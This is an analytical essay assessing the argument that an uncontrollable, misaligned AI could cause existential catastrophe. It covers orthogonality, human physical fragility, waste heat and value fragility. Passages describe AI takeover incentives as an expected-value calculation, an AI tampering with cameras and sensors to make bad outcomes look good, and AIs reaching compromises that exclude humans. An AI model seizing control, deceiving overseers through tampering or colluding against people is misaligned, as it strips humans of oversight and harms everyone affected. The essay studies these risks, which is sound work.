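# Why a misaligned, uncontrollable AI could cause an existential catastrophe: the argument from the size of the space of world states

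## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction, or could permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Researchers have several separate reasons for taking the possibility seriously, and one of them rests on a comparison of sizes. The world could be in an enormous number of different states, and humans could live in, or would want, only a few of them. If an AI reshapes the world with no regard for those few, the reasoning goes, the world will probably end up in one of the others. In steps:

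1. An AI transforms the world on a large scale, and humans cannot stop it.
2. Only a small part of the possible world states is acceptable to humans.
3. Nothing aims the AI at that part.
4. So the result probably lies outside it.

A *world state* is a complete description of the world at one time, including the composition of the air and the position of every person. The states that humans could accept form the *acceptable region*, which writers define in two ways. In the narrow version of the argument, the region includes every state in which humans survive. In the broad version, it includes only the states that preserve what humans value, so it might exclude a world where people survive but are permanently powerless.

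The steps of the argument appeared separately over several decades. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a BBC radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and eventually take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added that a machine may work so fast that its owners learn too late that they should have switched it off. He also imagined a machine that learns warfare from a war game with badly chosen rules and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, warned against attributing human motives to other kinds of mind. His example was old science-fiction covers on which giant insects carry off women in torn dresses, which assumes that an insect would find the women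 attractive. In 2009 he took up the broad version, arguing that a future lacking even one component of human value could be worth very little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated the question of how intelligent an AI is from that of what goals it has. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that humans would probably be unable to stop an AI far more intelligent than they are. The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, stated the counting step explicitly. They argued that most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable, so an unstoppable AI that nobody has tried to make safe will probably bring one about. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the general case for danger.

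Other arguments reach a similar conclusion without counting world states. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, works through six premises: capable planning systems become feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, versions that do not seek power are much harder to build than versions that do, some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, the damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that loss is an existential catastrophe. He put the probability of all six coming true by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised this to more than 10 per cent. So a fault in step 2 would defeat the argument from the size of the space of world states, but the worry about AI could still rest on other arguments.

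### Uncontrollable, misaligned, catastrophic

For step 1, the most exact definition comes from Critch and Krueger, who call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change humanity's habitat at least as significantly as everything humans have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It must also be impossible for any group of humans alive at the time to stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. Changing only its form does not count as stopping it.

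This is a demanding standard for impact, but meeting it requires much less than being superior to humans in every respect. Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough: outdoing the world's scientists and engineers at research, copying itself and consuming physical resources faster than civilisation could respond, or persuading nations to hand over their resources. They compare the second with a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. "An AI" also doesn't have to be a single program. Their term covers any collection of automated decision-making units, so many systems from different makers, with nobody in charge of the whole, could jointly satisfy step 1.

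Prepotence alone does not make the outcome bad. Humans who could no longer stop the transformation might still be able to steer it to some extent, and they could in principle like the result. The harm has to come from misalignment. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment, so "a misaligned prepotent AI would end humanity" is true by definition. All the uncertainty is then about how likely a prepotent AI is to be misaligned.

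Most writers use "misaligned" more loosely, for an AI whose goals differ in any degree from what humans want. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour more carefully, as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that stems from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because of a bad forecast is incompetent, not misaligned. An AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns, and in certain storms supplies only one of them because of a flaw in its objectives, is misaligned. It may do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten the whole future. The looser sense is better for testing the argument because it leaves open whether misalignment leads to catastrophe.

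Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, and also any future in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. A world only somewhat worse than it might have been does not qualify, so a defender of the broad version cannot make the acceptable region too small. If the region held only ideal futures, step 2 would be easy to grant, but ending up outside it would no longer amount to a catastrophe.

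Critch and Krueger chose extinction because it is comparatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. However, they leave open whether humanity would be extinct if digital emulations of human minds carried on after no biological humans remained. Someone who counts only biological humans would place such a world outside the narrow region but might still place it inside the broad one, so the broad region is not simply a smaller part of the narrow one.

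### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The thesis answers an objection to step 3, that an AI intelligent enough to remake the planet would also be intelligent enough to work out what is worth doing, and would aim for a good future without any help.

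Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An AI could have superhuman skill of this kind and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi. Some philosophers would call such an agent irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute this, because his claim is about what an agent can do, not whether its aims are reasonable. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains normally, except when they fall on a Tuesday. The man's preferences are very odd, but he could still be an excellent planner. Even if there are objective moral truths, and fully understanding them would move anyone to act on them, an AI might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

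Bostrom allows for a few minor exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical constructions and as physically possible systems. This thesis would support the argument nearly as well.

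The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an AI could have, and it implies nothing about how likely an AI that somebody actually builds is to have any particular goal. Bostrom notes that the thesis also does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects humans. He describes two ways people might know an AI's goals in advance. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goal they wanted, or they might build it from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, so that it inherits human motives. If either happened and the resulting goals were suitable, step 3 would be false even if the orthogonality thesis were true.

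Bostrom says that an AI devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That claim needs evidence from engineering. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason to be confident that intelligence will lead to good goals, but it doesn't justify confidence that the goals will be bad.

### What exactly is being counted?

Step 2 is about world states, but people who make the argument often shift to counting goals. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, for instance, refers to "most states of the world you could ultimately be pushing toward" and adds in brackets that this means most goals.

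In one simple model, the share of goals that lead to an acceptable world equals the share of world states that are acceptable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible world states, 3 of them acceptable. A goal is a ranking of all 1,000 from best to worst with no ties, every ranking has the same weight, and the AI always brings about the state it ranks first. Each state then comes first in an equal share of the rankings, so 3 in every 1,000 goals lead to an acceptable world.

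Real goals are seldom like that. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Many world states contain 32 new paperclips, some with people in them and some without, and the goal itself does not favour either kind. Whether people survive depends on the means the AI chooses and how far it goes to ensure success, so counting goals is not enough without an account of how an AI would pursue them. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary of a related argument by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a horse, which has its own aims and is useful, perhaps more useful than a horse that zealously optimised for something would be.

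A third option is to count trained AI systems, which is closest to how AIs are actually made. Developers train a system, and any goals it has come from that training, not from a random draw over all possible goals. Many different systems could share a goal, and a training method may produce some systems far more often than others. Bostrom describes a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together. This picture helps correct the habit of expecting human motives everywhere, but the small size of the cluster does not determine how often a given way of making minds will produce ones near it.

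### From a small share to a small probability

Calling the acceptable region "small" assumes a *measure*, a rule for how large a set of states is, and different measures give different answers. Suppose that humans needed the Earth's surface to stay between 270 and 320 kelvin (roughly −3 to 47 °C) and that the possible temperatures ran from 1 to 10,000 kelvin. Measured in degrees, the acceptable band is about 0.5 per cent of the range. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length, it is about 1.8 per cent. The choice of scale matters little here because both figures are small, but a complete world state has a vast number of features, and no measure for all of them together is obviously the right one.

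Grant that some measure is right, and call the acceptable region's share of it *s*. Step 2 then amounts to saying that *s* is small. Step 4 is about another number, *P*, the probability that the world ends up in the region. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 connects the two. What would connect them is a premise about how probability is spread over the possible outcomes, for example that no set of states is more than *k* times as probable as its share of the space. It would follow that

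*P* ≤ *k* × *s*.

If the acceptable region's share is one in a million and *k* is 1,000, the chance of an acceptable world is at most one in a thousand. Raising *k* to a million raises that limit to 1, so the small share no longer restricts the chance at all. Developers who try to build an AI that keeps people alive are in effect trying to make the probability of the acceptable region much larger than its share.

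Step 3 does not supply the missing premise. It takes a further assumption to conclude that an AI that nothing aims at the region is no more likely to hit it than the region's size implies. This assumption is close to what philosophers call the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this gap. They compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI with an arbitrarily generated planet, which humans would most likely not survive either. They add that the chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They do not estimate it. AI Impacts likewise call their related argument "suggestive but not watertight" and treat whether it succeeds as a quantitative question.

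The gap is harder to overlook when an AI is good at getting what it wants, because such an AI drives the world towards particular states rather than picking among possible states at random. Any wide spread of probability over outcomes must therefore reflect uncertainty about what the AI wants and how it would pursue it. We should be able to reduce some of that uncertainty with evidence about the conditions humans need, what happens when a powerful system optimises for a slightly wrong goal, which goals make control worth seeking, and which goals training tends to produce.

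## How many ways of changing the Earth would humans survive?

Critch and Krueger defend a narrow version of the claim, that humans could survive in only a small region of the space of world states. Their *human fragility argument* starts from the physical conditions a human body needs. The air has to contain oxygen and be free of many poisonous compounds. People also need liquid water, complex food that they can digest, and pressure, temperature and radiation within certain limits. A significant change to any one of these conditions could kill everyone.

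Machines can work in a much wider range of conditions than humans can survive. Engineers already build them for the ocean, space and Mars, and humans can visit those places only while machines keep the conditions around their bodies safe. So an AI could change the Earth in ways that kill people while it continues to work well. The first changes might do little harm. But an AI that humans cannot stop could keep changing the planet, and many kinds of change would remove a condition humans need if they built up for long enough. Critch and Krueger think that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but they worry because there are many routes and any one of them would be enough.

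This is why they compare an arbitrarily generated AI, one that nobody has tried to make safe, to an arbitrarily generated planet.

Heat shows how narrow the conditions for human survival are. The body holds its core temperature at about 36.8 °C, give or take half a degree, according to *Heat, humidity and health impacts*, and sweating stops cooling it when the air is both hot and humid. Researchers therefore use the *wet-bulb temperature*, the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in the surrounding air. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* traces the most-cited survival limit, six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, to the climate scientists Sherwood and Huber. They estimated that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before such heat occurred somewhere on Earth every year.

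Many people would die in milder heat than that. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reports climate-chamber tests in which core temperature began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C. For older adults in the shade, *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the six-hour survival limit as low as a wet-bulb temperature of 21.9 °C in very dry air, when the air temperature is 46.4 °C. The highest temperature a person can survive therefore depends on humidity, age, exertion and length of exposure. These limits assume no artificial cooling. Air conditioning lets people survive greater heat for as long as someone keeps the power supply running.

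### Ten conditions at once

Suppose that survival depends on ten conditions, and that an AI's transformation of the Earth leaves each one intact with probability 1/2, independently of the others. All ten then hold with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If each condition instead has a 0.99 chance of staying intact, all ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Humans are equally fragile in both cases, in that losing any one condition kills them. A longer list of human needs raises the overall risk, but the size of that risk also depends on the risk to each need, which we can't work out from the length of the list.

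Independence also matters, though how much depends on how likely each condition is to hold. If each of the ten conditions has a 1/2 chance and they all hold or fail together, humans survive half the time, about 500 times as often as if the conditions were independent. If each has a 0.99 chance, independence hardly matters, because the chance that all ten hold is between 90 and 99 per cent however the conditions are related.

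The conditions for human survival would probably hold or fail together to a large extent, because the same safeguards could protect all of them. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the safeguards work and keep each condition intact with probability 0.99, and a 70 per cent chance that they fail and leave each at 1/2. With ten conditions, humanity's chance of survival is 27 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the safeguards work. Another ten conditions would lower it only to about 25 per cent. Treating the original ten as independent, each with its average chance of about 65 per cent, would wrongly give about 1.3 per cent.

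So the chance of survival depends much more on whether anything protects the conditions humans need than on how many there are. Critch and Krueger likewise concede that the answer depends on how much effort people put into safety. They then contrast two bodies of research on hazardous technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that we should expect serious failures in complex, tightly coupled systems, where parts interact in unforeseen ways and trouble spreads quickly. If AI made the whole world into such a system, catastrophe would be the default. Research on highly reliable organisations, however, suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident.

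A prepotent AI would have to keep the Earth survivable for humans indefinitely, not just for decades, because humans could never take back control from it. With a 90 per cent chance of getting through each century, humanity would have only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten. If the 10 per cent risk instead halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 81 per cent. Critch and Krueger ask whether anyone could make a prepotent AI that reliable. They don't answer, but they suggest building highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent instead.

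### A world that starts out habitable

The comparison with a random planet leaves out that an AI would start from an Earth that already keeps about eight billion people alive. It would have to change the Earth by some amount before any condition for human survival failed, so the danger depends on how large its changes are and in what direction. The Earth's current state also looks fairly stable when left to nature. Critch and Krueger note that no natural event has wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, and that Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the risk for the next century at about 1 per cent at most.

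They argue that these conditions are not necessarily easy to maintain, even though they have lasted for as long as humans have. Their argument relies on the definition of prepotence, under which the change is at least as large as everything humans have done to the Earth and humans cannot stop it. Humans can survive a change that large. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were that large by definition, and humans came through them in far greater numbers than before. But people made those changes, and people have reasons to hold back when they make their own surroundings unlivable. If humans cannot stop a transformation, that check is gone, and the change may continue.

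Waste heat makes it possible to put numbers on this. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. At present it adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is tiny compared with the 2.7 watts from human greenhouse gases. But energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year in the industrial era, and Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what would happen if growth of this kind went on. With the Earth's average temperature at 288 kelvin and absorbed sunlight at 238 watts per square metre, their equation for the warming Δ*T* caused by waste heat *Q* is

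Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1].

Balbi and Lingam adopt two thresholds for dangerous warming, about 6 K and about 42 K. They also discuss a limit of 12 K, which Sherwood and Huber proposed because of heat stress. Starting from today's 0.04 watts, the equation gives these times for reaching all three:

| Warming | What happens | At 2% growth a year | At 10% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
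| 6 K | Biodiversity may collapse worldwide | about 315 years | about 65 years |
| 12 K | Large areas become too hot for placental mammals, including humans | about 350 years | about 73 years |
| 42 K | The Earth may start to lose its liquid water | about 420 years | about 88 years |

The 10 per cent column is hypothetical, but an economy that machines ran and expanded by themselves might grow much faster than ours. Even if greater efficiency cut waste heat to a tenth, it would delay each threshold by only about 116 years at 2 per cent growth. Balbi and Lingam's model is deliberately simple, and they offer it as a guide to the main trends, not as a detailed climate forecast.

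The same equation also supports the objection. If energy use levelled off at 100 times today's, waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 1.2 K, and at 1,000 times, by about 11 K. Humans could therefore survive the heat from an enormous transformation if it stopped in time. Prepotence means that humans cannot stop the change, but it might still stop if growth ran out of materials or uses. Balbi and Lingam also describe ways to keep growing without overheating the planet, such as shading the Earth or moving industry into space. Humans who had lost control could not insist on any of these. They would depend on whatever was driving the growth, and whether an AI would choose to spare them is a separate question.

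### Could it happen by accident?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND Corporation, is more optimistic that humans would survive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes a project that started from the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. His team looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They judged that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads were used. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

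This points to a weakness in the ten-condition example, which treats the Earth as one place. Humans would go extinct only if at least one condition failed in every place they could live. If there were 1,000 refuges, each with an independent 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten conditions, at least one would survive about 62 per cent of the time. But refuges share an atmosphere, so their chances are not independent. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, but that a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases (less than the mass of plastic people make each year) would leave nowhere.

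Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade humans to help, hide what it was doing, and be able to carry on without humans. The human fragility argument does not require an AI to aim at extinction. In the waste-heat case, people die as a side effect of growth that somebody wanted for other reasons. Vermeer's team studied attempts to kill everyone, so its results are limited evidence about side effects that take centuries to build up. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once humans lose control they will probably not regain it, so an AI would be in no hurry. Still, the RAND work is a good reason to doubt that a large disaster in the next few decades would kill everyone as a mere by-product.

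The argument also doesn't require the AI to be a single agent or to have goals. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that happens to supply it. The first system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent, though no single team set out to make it so. They also imagine a version without AI, in which half of humanity suddenly thinks a thousand times faster. If polluting industries sped up the most, people could rapidly wreck their own environment.

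Critch has since developed this into a forecast. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single human or machine is the cause. In comments on a later essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives a 35 per cent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence systems and goes extinct as a result. He adds a further 50 per cent for a slower process, for a total of 85 per cent by 2050. In that process, automated industries would become able to sustain an economy without people, and humanity would gradually hand over control and die from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. His co-author Krueger (2026) is less specific, writing in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that extinction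 is not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not".

These are personal judgements that cannot be derived from the fragility argument alone, because they also depend on how likely people are to build such systems and lose control of them. One reader of Critch's essay objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. Those people might well act once they agreed on where things were heading. In the slow version they would have years to notice the damage, but they would have to act while they still had enough power over the machines to stop it.

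## How much of what humans value is kept if an AI's values are slightly different?

An AI could preserve every physical condition for human life and still produce a future that hardly anyone would want. In the broad version of the argument, such a future lies outside the acceptable region. Developers generally try to give AI systems good goals, so an AI might end up with values close to human ones but not identical to them. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly the future loses value as the AI's values diverge from ours.

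In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single human value could make the future nearly worthless. A mind that cared about almost everything humans care about, but didn't mind repetition, might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy most, without caring whether they correspond to anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind with every human value except the value of conscious experience might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

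He claims that more than one omission would be this destructive, but not that every omission would. He says the claim rests on about three-quarters of the posts he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he won't repeat them. The essay therefore illustrates the conclusion more than it proves it.

In his argument about boredom, Yudkowsky says that evolution gave humans a desire for novelty for its own sake, which we still have when novelty has stopped being useful. An intelligent agent without this desire would try new things only when doing so helped it reach its goal. For example, a diner who wants only the best meal in town would try new restaurants for as long as the search seemed worth the trouble, then eat at the best one every night. Yudkowsky expects the vast majority of possible goal-maximising agents to behave like this diner, though the ones people actually build may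 not.

### Is this only a prejudice in favour of humans?

A natural reply is that a galaxy full of beings with their own interests might be good even if it didn't suit us and we couldn't understand them. Yudkowsky agrees, and in *Value is Fragile* he describes a civilisation of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures and goals as what the future looks like if things go right. But he doubts that it would come about without anyone wanting it. Some humans value a varied and surprising universe, but an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to act on that value.

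It also wouldn't be enough for the AI's values to be complicated. A machine could fill the universe with patterns that never repeat, like the digits of pi, and the universe might still contain no conscious beings. Consciousness alone isn't enough either, because a conscious being may care about nobody's welfare except its own.

This is a good answer to the charge of narrow-mindedness. It also makes the acceptable region larger than "human values" suggests, since the region includes civilisations with no human tastes, as long as someone in them is living well. But it doesn't show that developers would fail to pass these broader values on to an AI.

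### Two value systems, optimised hard

People often take a more general lesson from Yudkowsky's examples. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith puts it roughly as the claim that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) tends to produce a future without value. This is called value fragility. It can be stated more generally as the claim that if someone optimises the future intensely for one value system, the result will be worth little by the standards of any other, even one that differs only slightly.

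The claim has exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be satisfied by a universe that an AI has filled with paperclips. A person who cares only about preventing suffering might not object to that universe either, since paperclips don't suffer. And if an AI cares somewhat about whether humans get what they want, its ideal future will contain some of what humans want.

Value fragility is also separate from whether people would agree after enough reflection. Two people with different moral views today might eventually reach the same values, and fragility would then cause no problem between them. They might instead settle on different values and still be quite happy with each other's ideal worlds. Fragility becomes a problem when people still differ after reflection and someone optimises hard for one set of values.

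How hard the AI optimises matters here. If an AI tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what each word means, it would probably behave in most everyday situations much as a truly helpful and honest system would. The usual reason to expect a large divergence later is *extremal Goodhart*, in which a proxy stops agreeing with the true goal at the extreme values that strong optimisation reaches. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

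Value fragility is most relevant to how good the future would be after an AI took control, and has less to do with whether the AI would want control. Suppose an AI scores a world run by humans at 99 and a world it runs itself at 100. If it is certain to succeed and doesn't object to anything it would have to do along the way, it gains one point by taking over. An AI with excellent values could have the same incentive, unless those values include an objection to taking over.

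Value fragility matters more if a takeover might fail. Suppose a failed attempt scores 0 and the AI chooses the option with the highest expected score. With the scores above, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were more than 99 per cent. But if a small difference in values can make the AI's ideal world nearly worthless to humans, a world that humans have optimised for their own values may also be nearly worthless to the AI. If the AI scores that world at 1 instead of 99, any chance of success above 1 per cent makes the attempt worthwhile. People could weaken this incentive by making credible promises to share power or resources, so that the AI expects a tolerable future without a takeover.

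### Leaving a value out, or getting it slightly wrong

Yudkowsky's examples all remove a value completely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that this is a strange way to test for fragility, because showing that value is lost when one of its components is missing implies little about smaller errors. Smaller errors seem more likely in a system that learns from many examples.

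In a simple model, humans value ten things, and the worth of a future is the geometric mean of the shares of resources that the ten receive (the tenth root of the product of the shares). The best division gives each of them 10 per cent. If an AI misjudged their importance and gave five of them 11 per cent each and the other five 9 per cent each, the future would be worth 99.5 per cent as much as the best one. If it gave each of five twice as much as each of the other five, the future would still be worth about 94 per cent as much as the best one. But if it left out one of the ten, the product would be zero and the future would be worth nothing.

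Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small differences are harmless, and the reason can be stated exactly. Let *U* be the true utility function and *U′* the AI's version, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε in any world state. Call the best state by the true function *s*\* and the state that the AI chooses *s′*. Then

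*U*(*s′*) ≥ *U′*(*s′*) − ε ≥ *U′*(*s*\*) − ε ≥ *U*(*s*\*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the AI prefers *s′* to every other state. If we score states from 0 to 100 and the AI's score for each state is within one point of ours, the state it chooses is at most two points worse by our scoring than the best state, however hard it optimises.

They worry about an AI whose values are nearly right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few others. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding results that look good to them. Most of the time, these results are good. But the AI could also tamper with the cameras and sensors people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. This outcome would score highly by the AI's values, and an AI that searches widely enough might find it.

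The ten-value model can fail in the same way. Suppose the AI scores a future by a weighted average of the ten shares instead of their geometric mean, with a weight of 0.11 on one value and about 0.099 on each of the others. Its weights are all nearly right. At an equal division, both the AI's score and the human score are 0.1, and they stay almost the same for divisions close to equal, so examples from a balanced world would barely reveal the error. But the weighted average is highest when the value with the largest weight gets everything, and that future is worth nothing by the human measure. An AI could therefore give weight to every human value and still ruin the future, because it failed to learn that none of them can replace the rest.

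Grace thinks systems that learn from data are less likely to make catastrophic errors. She compares values with faces. A face without a nose no longer looks like a face, so one could call faces fragile too, but image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. That is a mistake children make when drawing from memory. Similarly, she suggests, someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that machines can learn from examples.

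Jenner and Treutlein reply that generating a typical face is a different task from finding the best possible one. A generator only has to produce images like its training examples. If someone searches for the image that a face-recognition system rates as most face-like, the result isn't a face, at least with the systems that existed when Jenner and Treutlein wrote. An AI that surpasses humans would also have to go beyond its training examples, because nobody has examples of superhuman performance to give it.

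Grace and her critics are describing two different uses of what a system has learned. Her comparison is encouraging about AI systems that act much as the people in their training data would, but less so about a system that searches every available future for the one that scores highest. An AI that transforms the planet could be either kind, or something in between.

The meaning of "slightly different" is also unclear. Changing one character in a computer program can stop it from working, while a small change to every pixel in a photograph is hard to notice. Two descriptions of human values might likewise seem almost the same to us but differ greatly in how an AI stores them. Calling a difference in values slight requires a measure of distance, just as calling a region of world states small requires a measure of size, and the two sides in this dispute have not agreed on a measure of distance.

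Imperfect learning can still be reliable enough to use. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay by Carlsmith, gives the example of image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can be adequate for practical work, even on unfamiliar images. He thinks AIs with alien motivations might also be reliable enough, but he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this when the AIs are smarter than humans and have to turn down chances to gain power over them.

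### Would you trust another human with the universe?

If value fragility holds as stated above, so that any slight difference in values is ruinous under strong optimisation, then slight differences between people should be ruinous too. Grace observes that different humans would probably still have somewhat different values after reflecting for as long as they liked. Human values therefore occupy a region of possible values, and an AI whose values fell inside it would be no worse for you, on average, than some other person deciding the long-run future. Even a single person might end up in different parts of the region depending on how their reflection went.

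Carlsmith extends the argument to differences between humans. Some of his friends think that repeating the best experience for ever would be fine, or that pleasant illusions are as good as the real thing. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, the future these friends consider ideal would be worth almost nothing. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, whose priority is to prevent suffering, agree on a great deal today. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share several stops, then separate and end on opposite sides of the map.

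The problem is worse when people are self-interested, because even values of the same form can then conflict. If Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants everything for Sally, their ideal futures are opposed. By the same reasoning, people can be in conflict with their own future selves, because anyone's values may shift a little after reading a book or falling in love. This ultimately implies that you should trust only your present self with the future.

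Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, and hardly anyone does. A defender of value fragility therefore has to explain what protects humans from one another. One possible explanation is that people's values would converge if they reflected on them, which Carlsmith calls a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that people care about one another's aims, so a good future for one person includes much of what others want. This may well be true of many humans, but then the protection comes from an attitude towards others, which an AI could have without matching human values in every detail.

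Another response, from Jenner and Treutlein, is that the differences between humans are mostly of the harmless kind, and that everyone would object to the AI that tampers with the sensors if they knew what it was doing. This seems the most plausible response for ordinary moral disagreements, though it doesn't fit Carlsmith's utilitarians very well. But if humans can differ and still have good futures by one another's standards, then some differences are tolerable. Anyone making the argument then has to show that an AI's values would differ by more than that, not just that they would be imperfect.

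Carlsmith expects that many humans, given complete control, would create a far better world than one full of paperclips. He thinks the larger problem is the assumption that anyone gets complete control. People have never had identical values, and they manage to live together partly because laws, incentives and the power of others keep each of them in check. A commenter on his essay similarly argued that every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion for that reason.

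This is reassuring about AI systems that remain part of a society with checks on their power, but much less so about an AI that humans cannot stop, which has by definition escaped those checks. Several AIs that limit one another would not necessarily help either. If one aims to make staples and another thumbtacks, they may reach a compromise that is fair to both but excludes humans.

### How narrow is the target?

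In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future *mostly great* if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They conclude that, even if humanity survives, probably only a narrow range of possible futures would be mostly great.

They ask the reader to imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, without war, environmental destruction or much animal suffering. Even this world might have a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They could be treating vast numbers of conscious digital beings as property, or acting on a mistaken theory of wellbeing. The main theories of wellbeing focus on pleasant experience, on getting what you want, or on goods such as knowledge and friendship. These theories mostly imply the same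 ways of helping people today, but they would imply different choices for a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how one flaw can remove most of a future's value by modelling that value as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future better than 75 per cent of the others has a value of only 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent of them has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures have at least half the value of that 99.9th-percentile future. If value works this way, a future can score well on most factors and still miss most of the value it could have had.

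Much also depends on how value grows with scale. If twice the resources can support twice the value, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve at most about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that setting an upper limit on value usually doesn't make the target larger. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to its resources. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and the view counts good and bad things separately, a very small proportion of bad things can keep the future from being mostly great.

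These results support the argument about AI less than they first appear to. If we measure humanity's potential by the best feasible future, a happy civilisation spread across one galaxy has lost almost all of that potential and so counts as an existential catastrophe, even though most people would be delighted with such a future. Even if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, the range of acceptable futures need not be as narrow, and it is much wider for someone who would settle for common-sense utopia.

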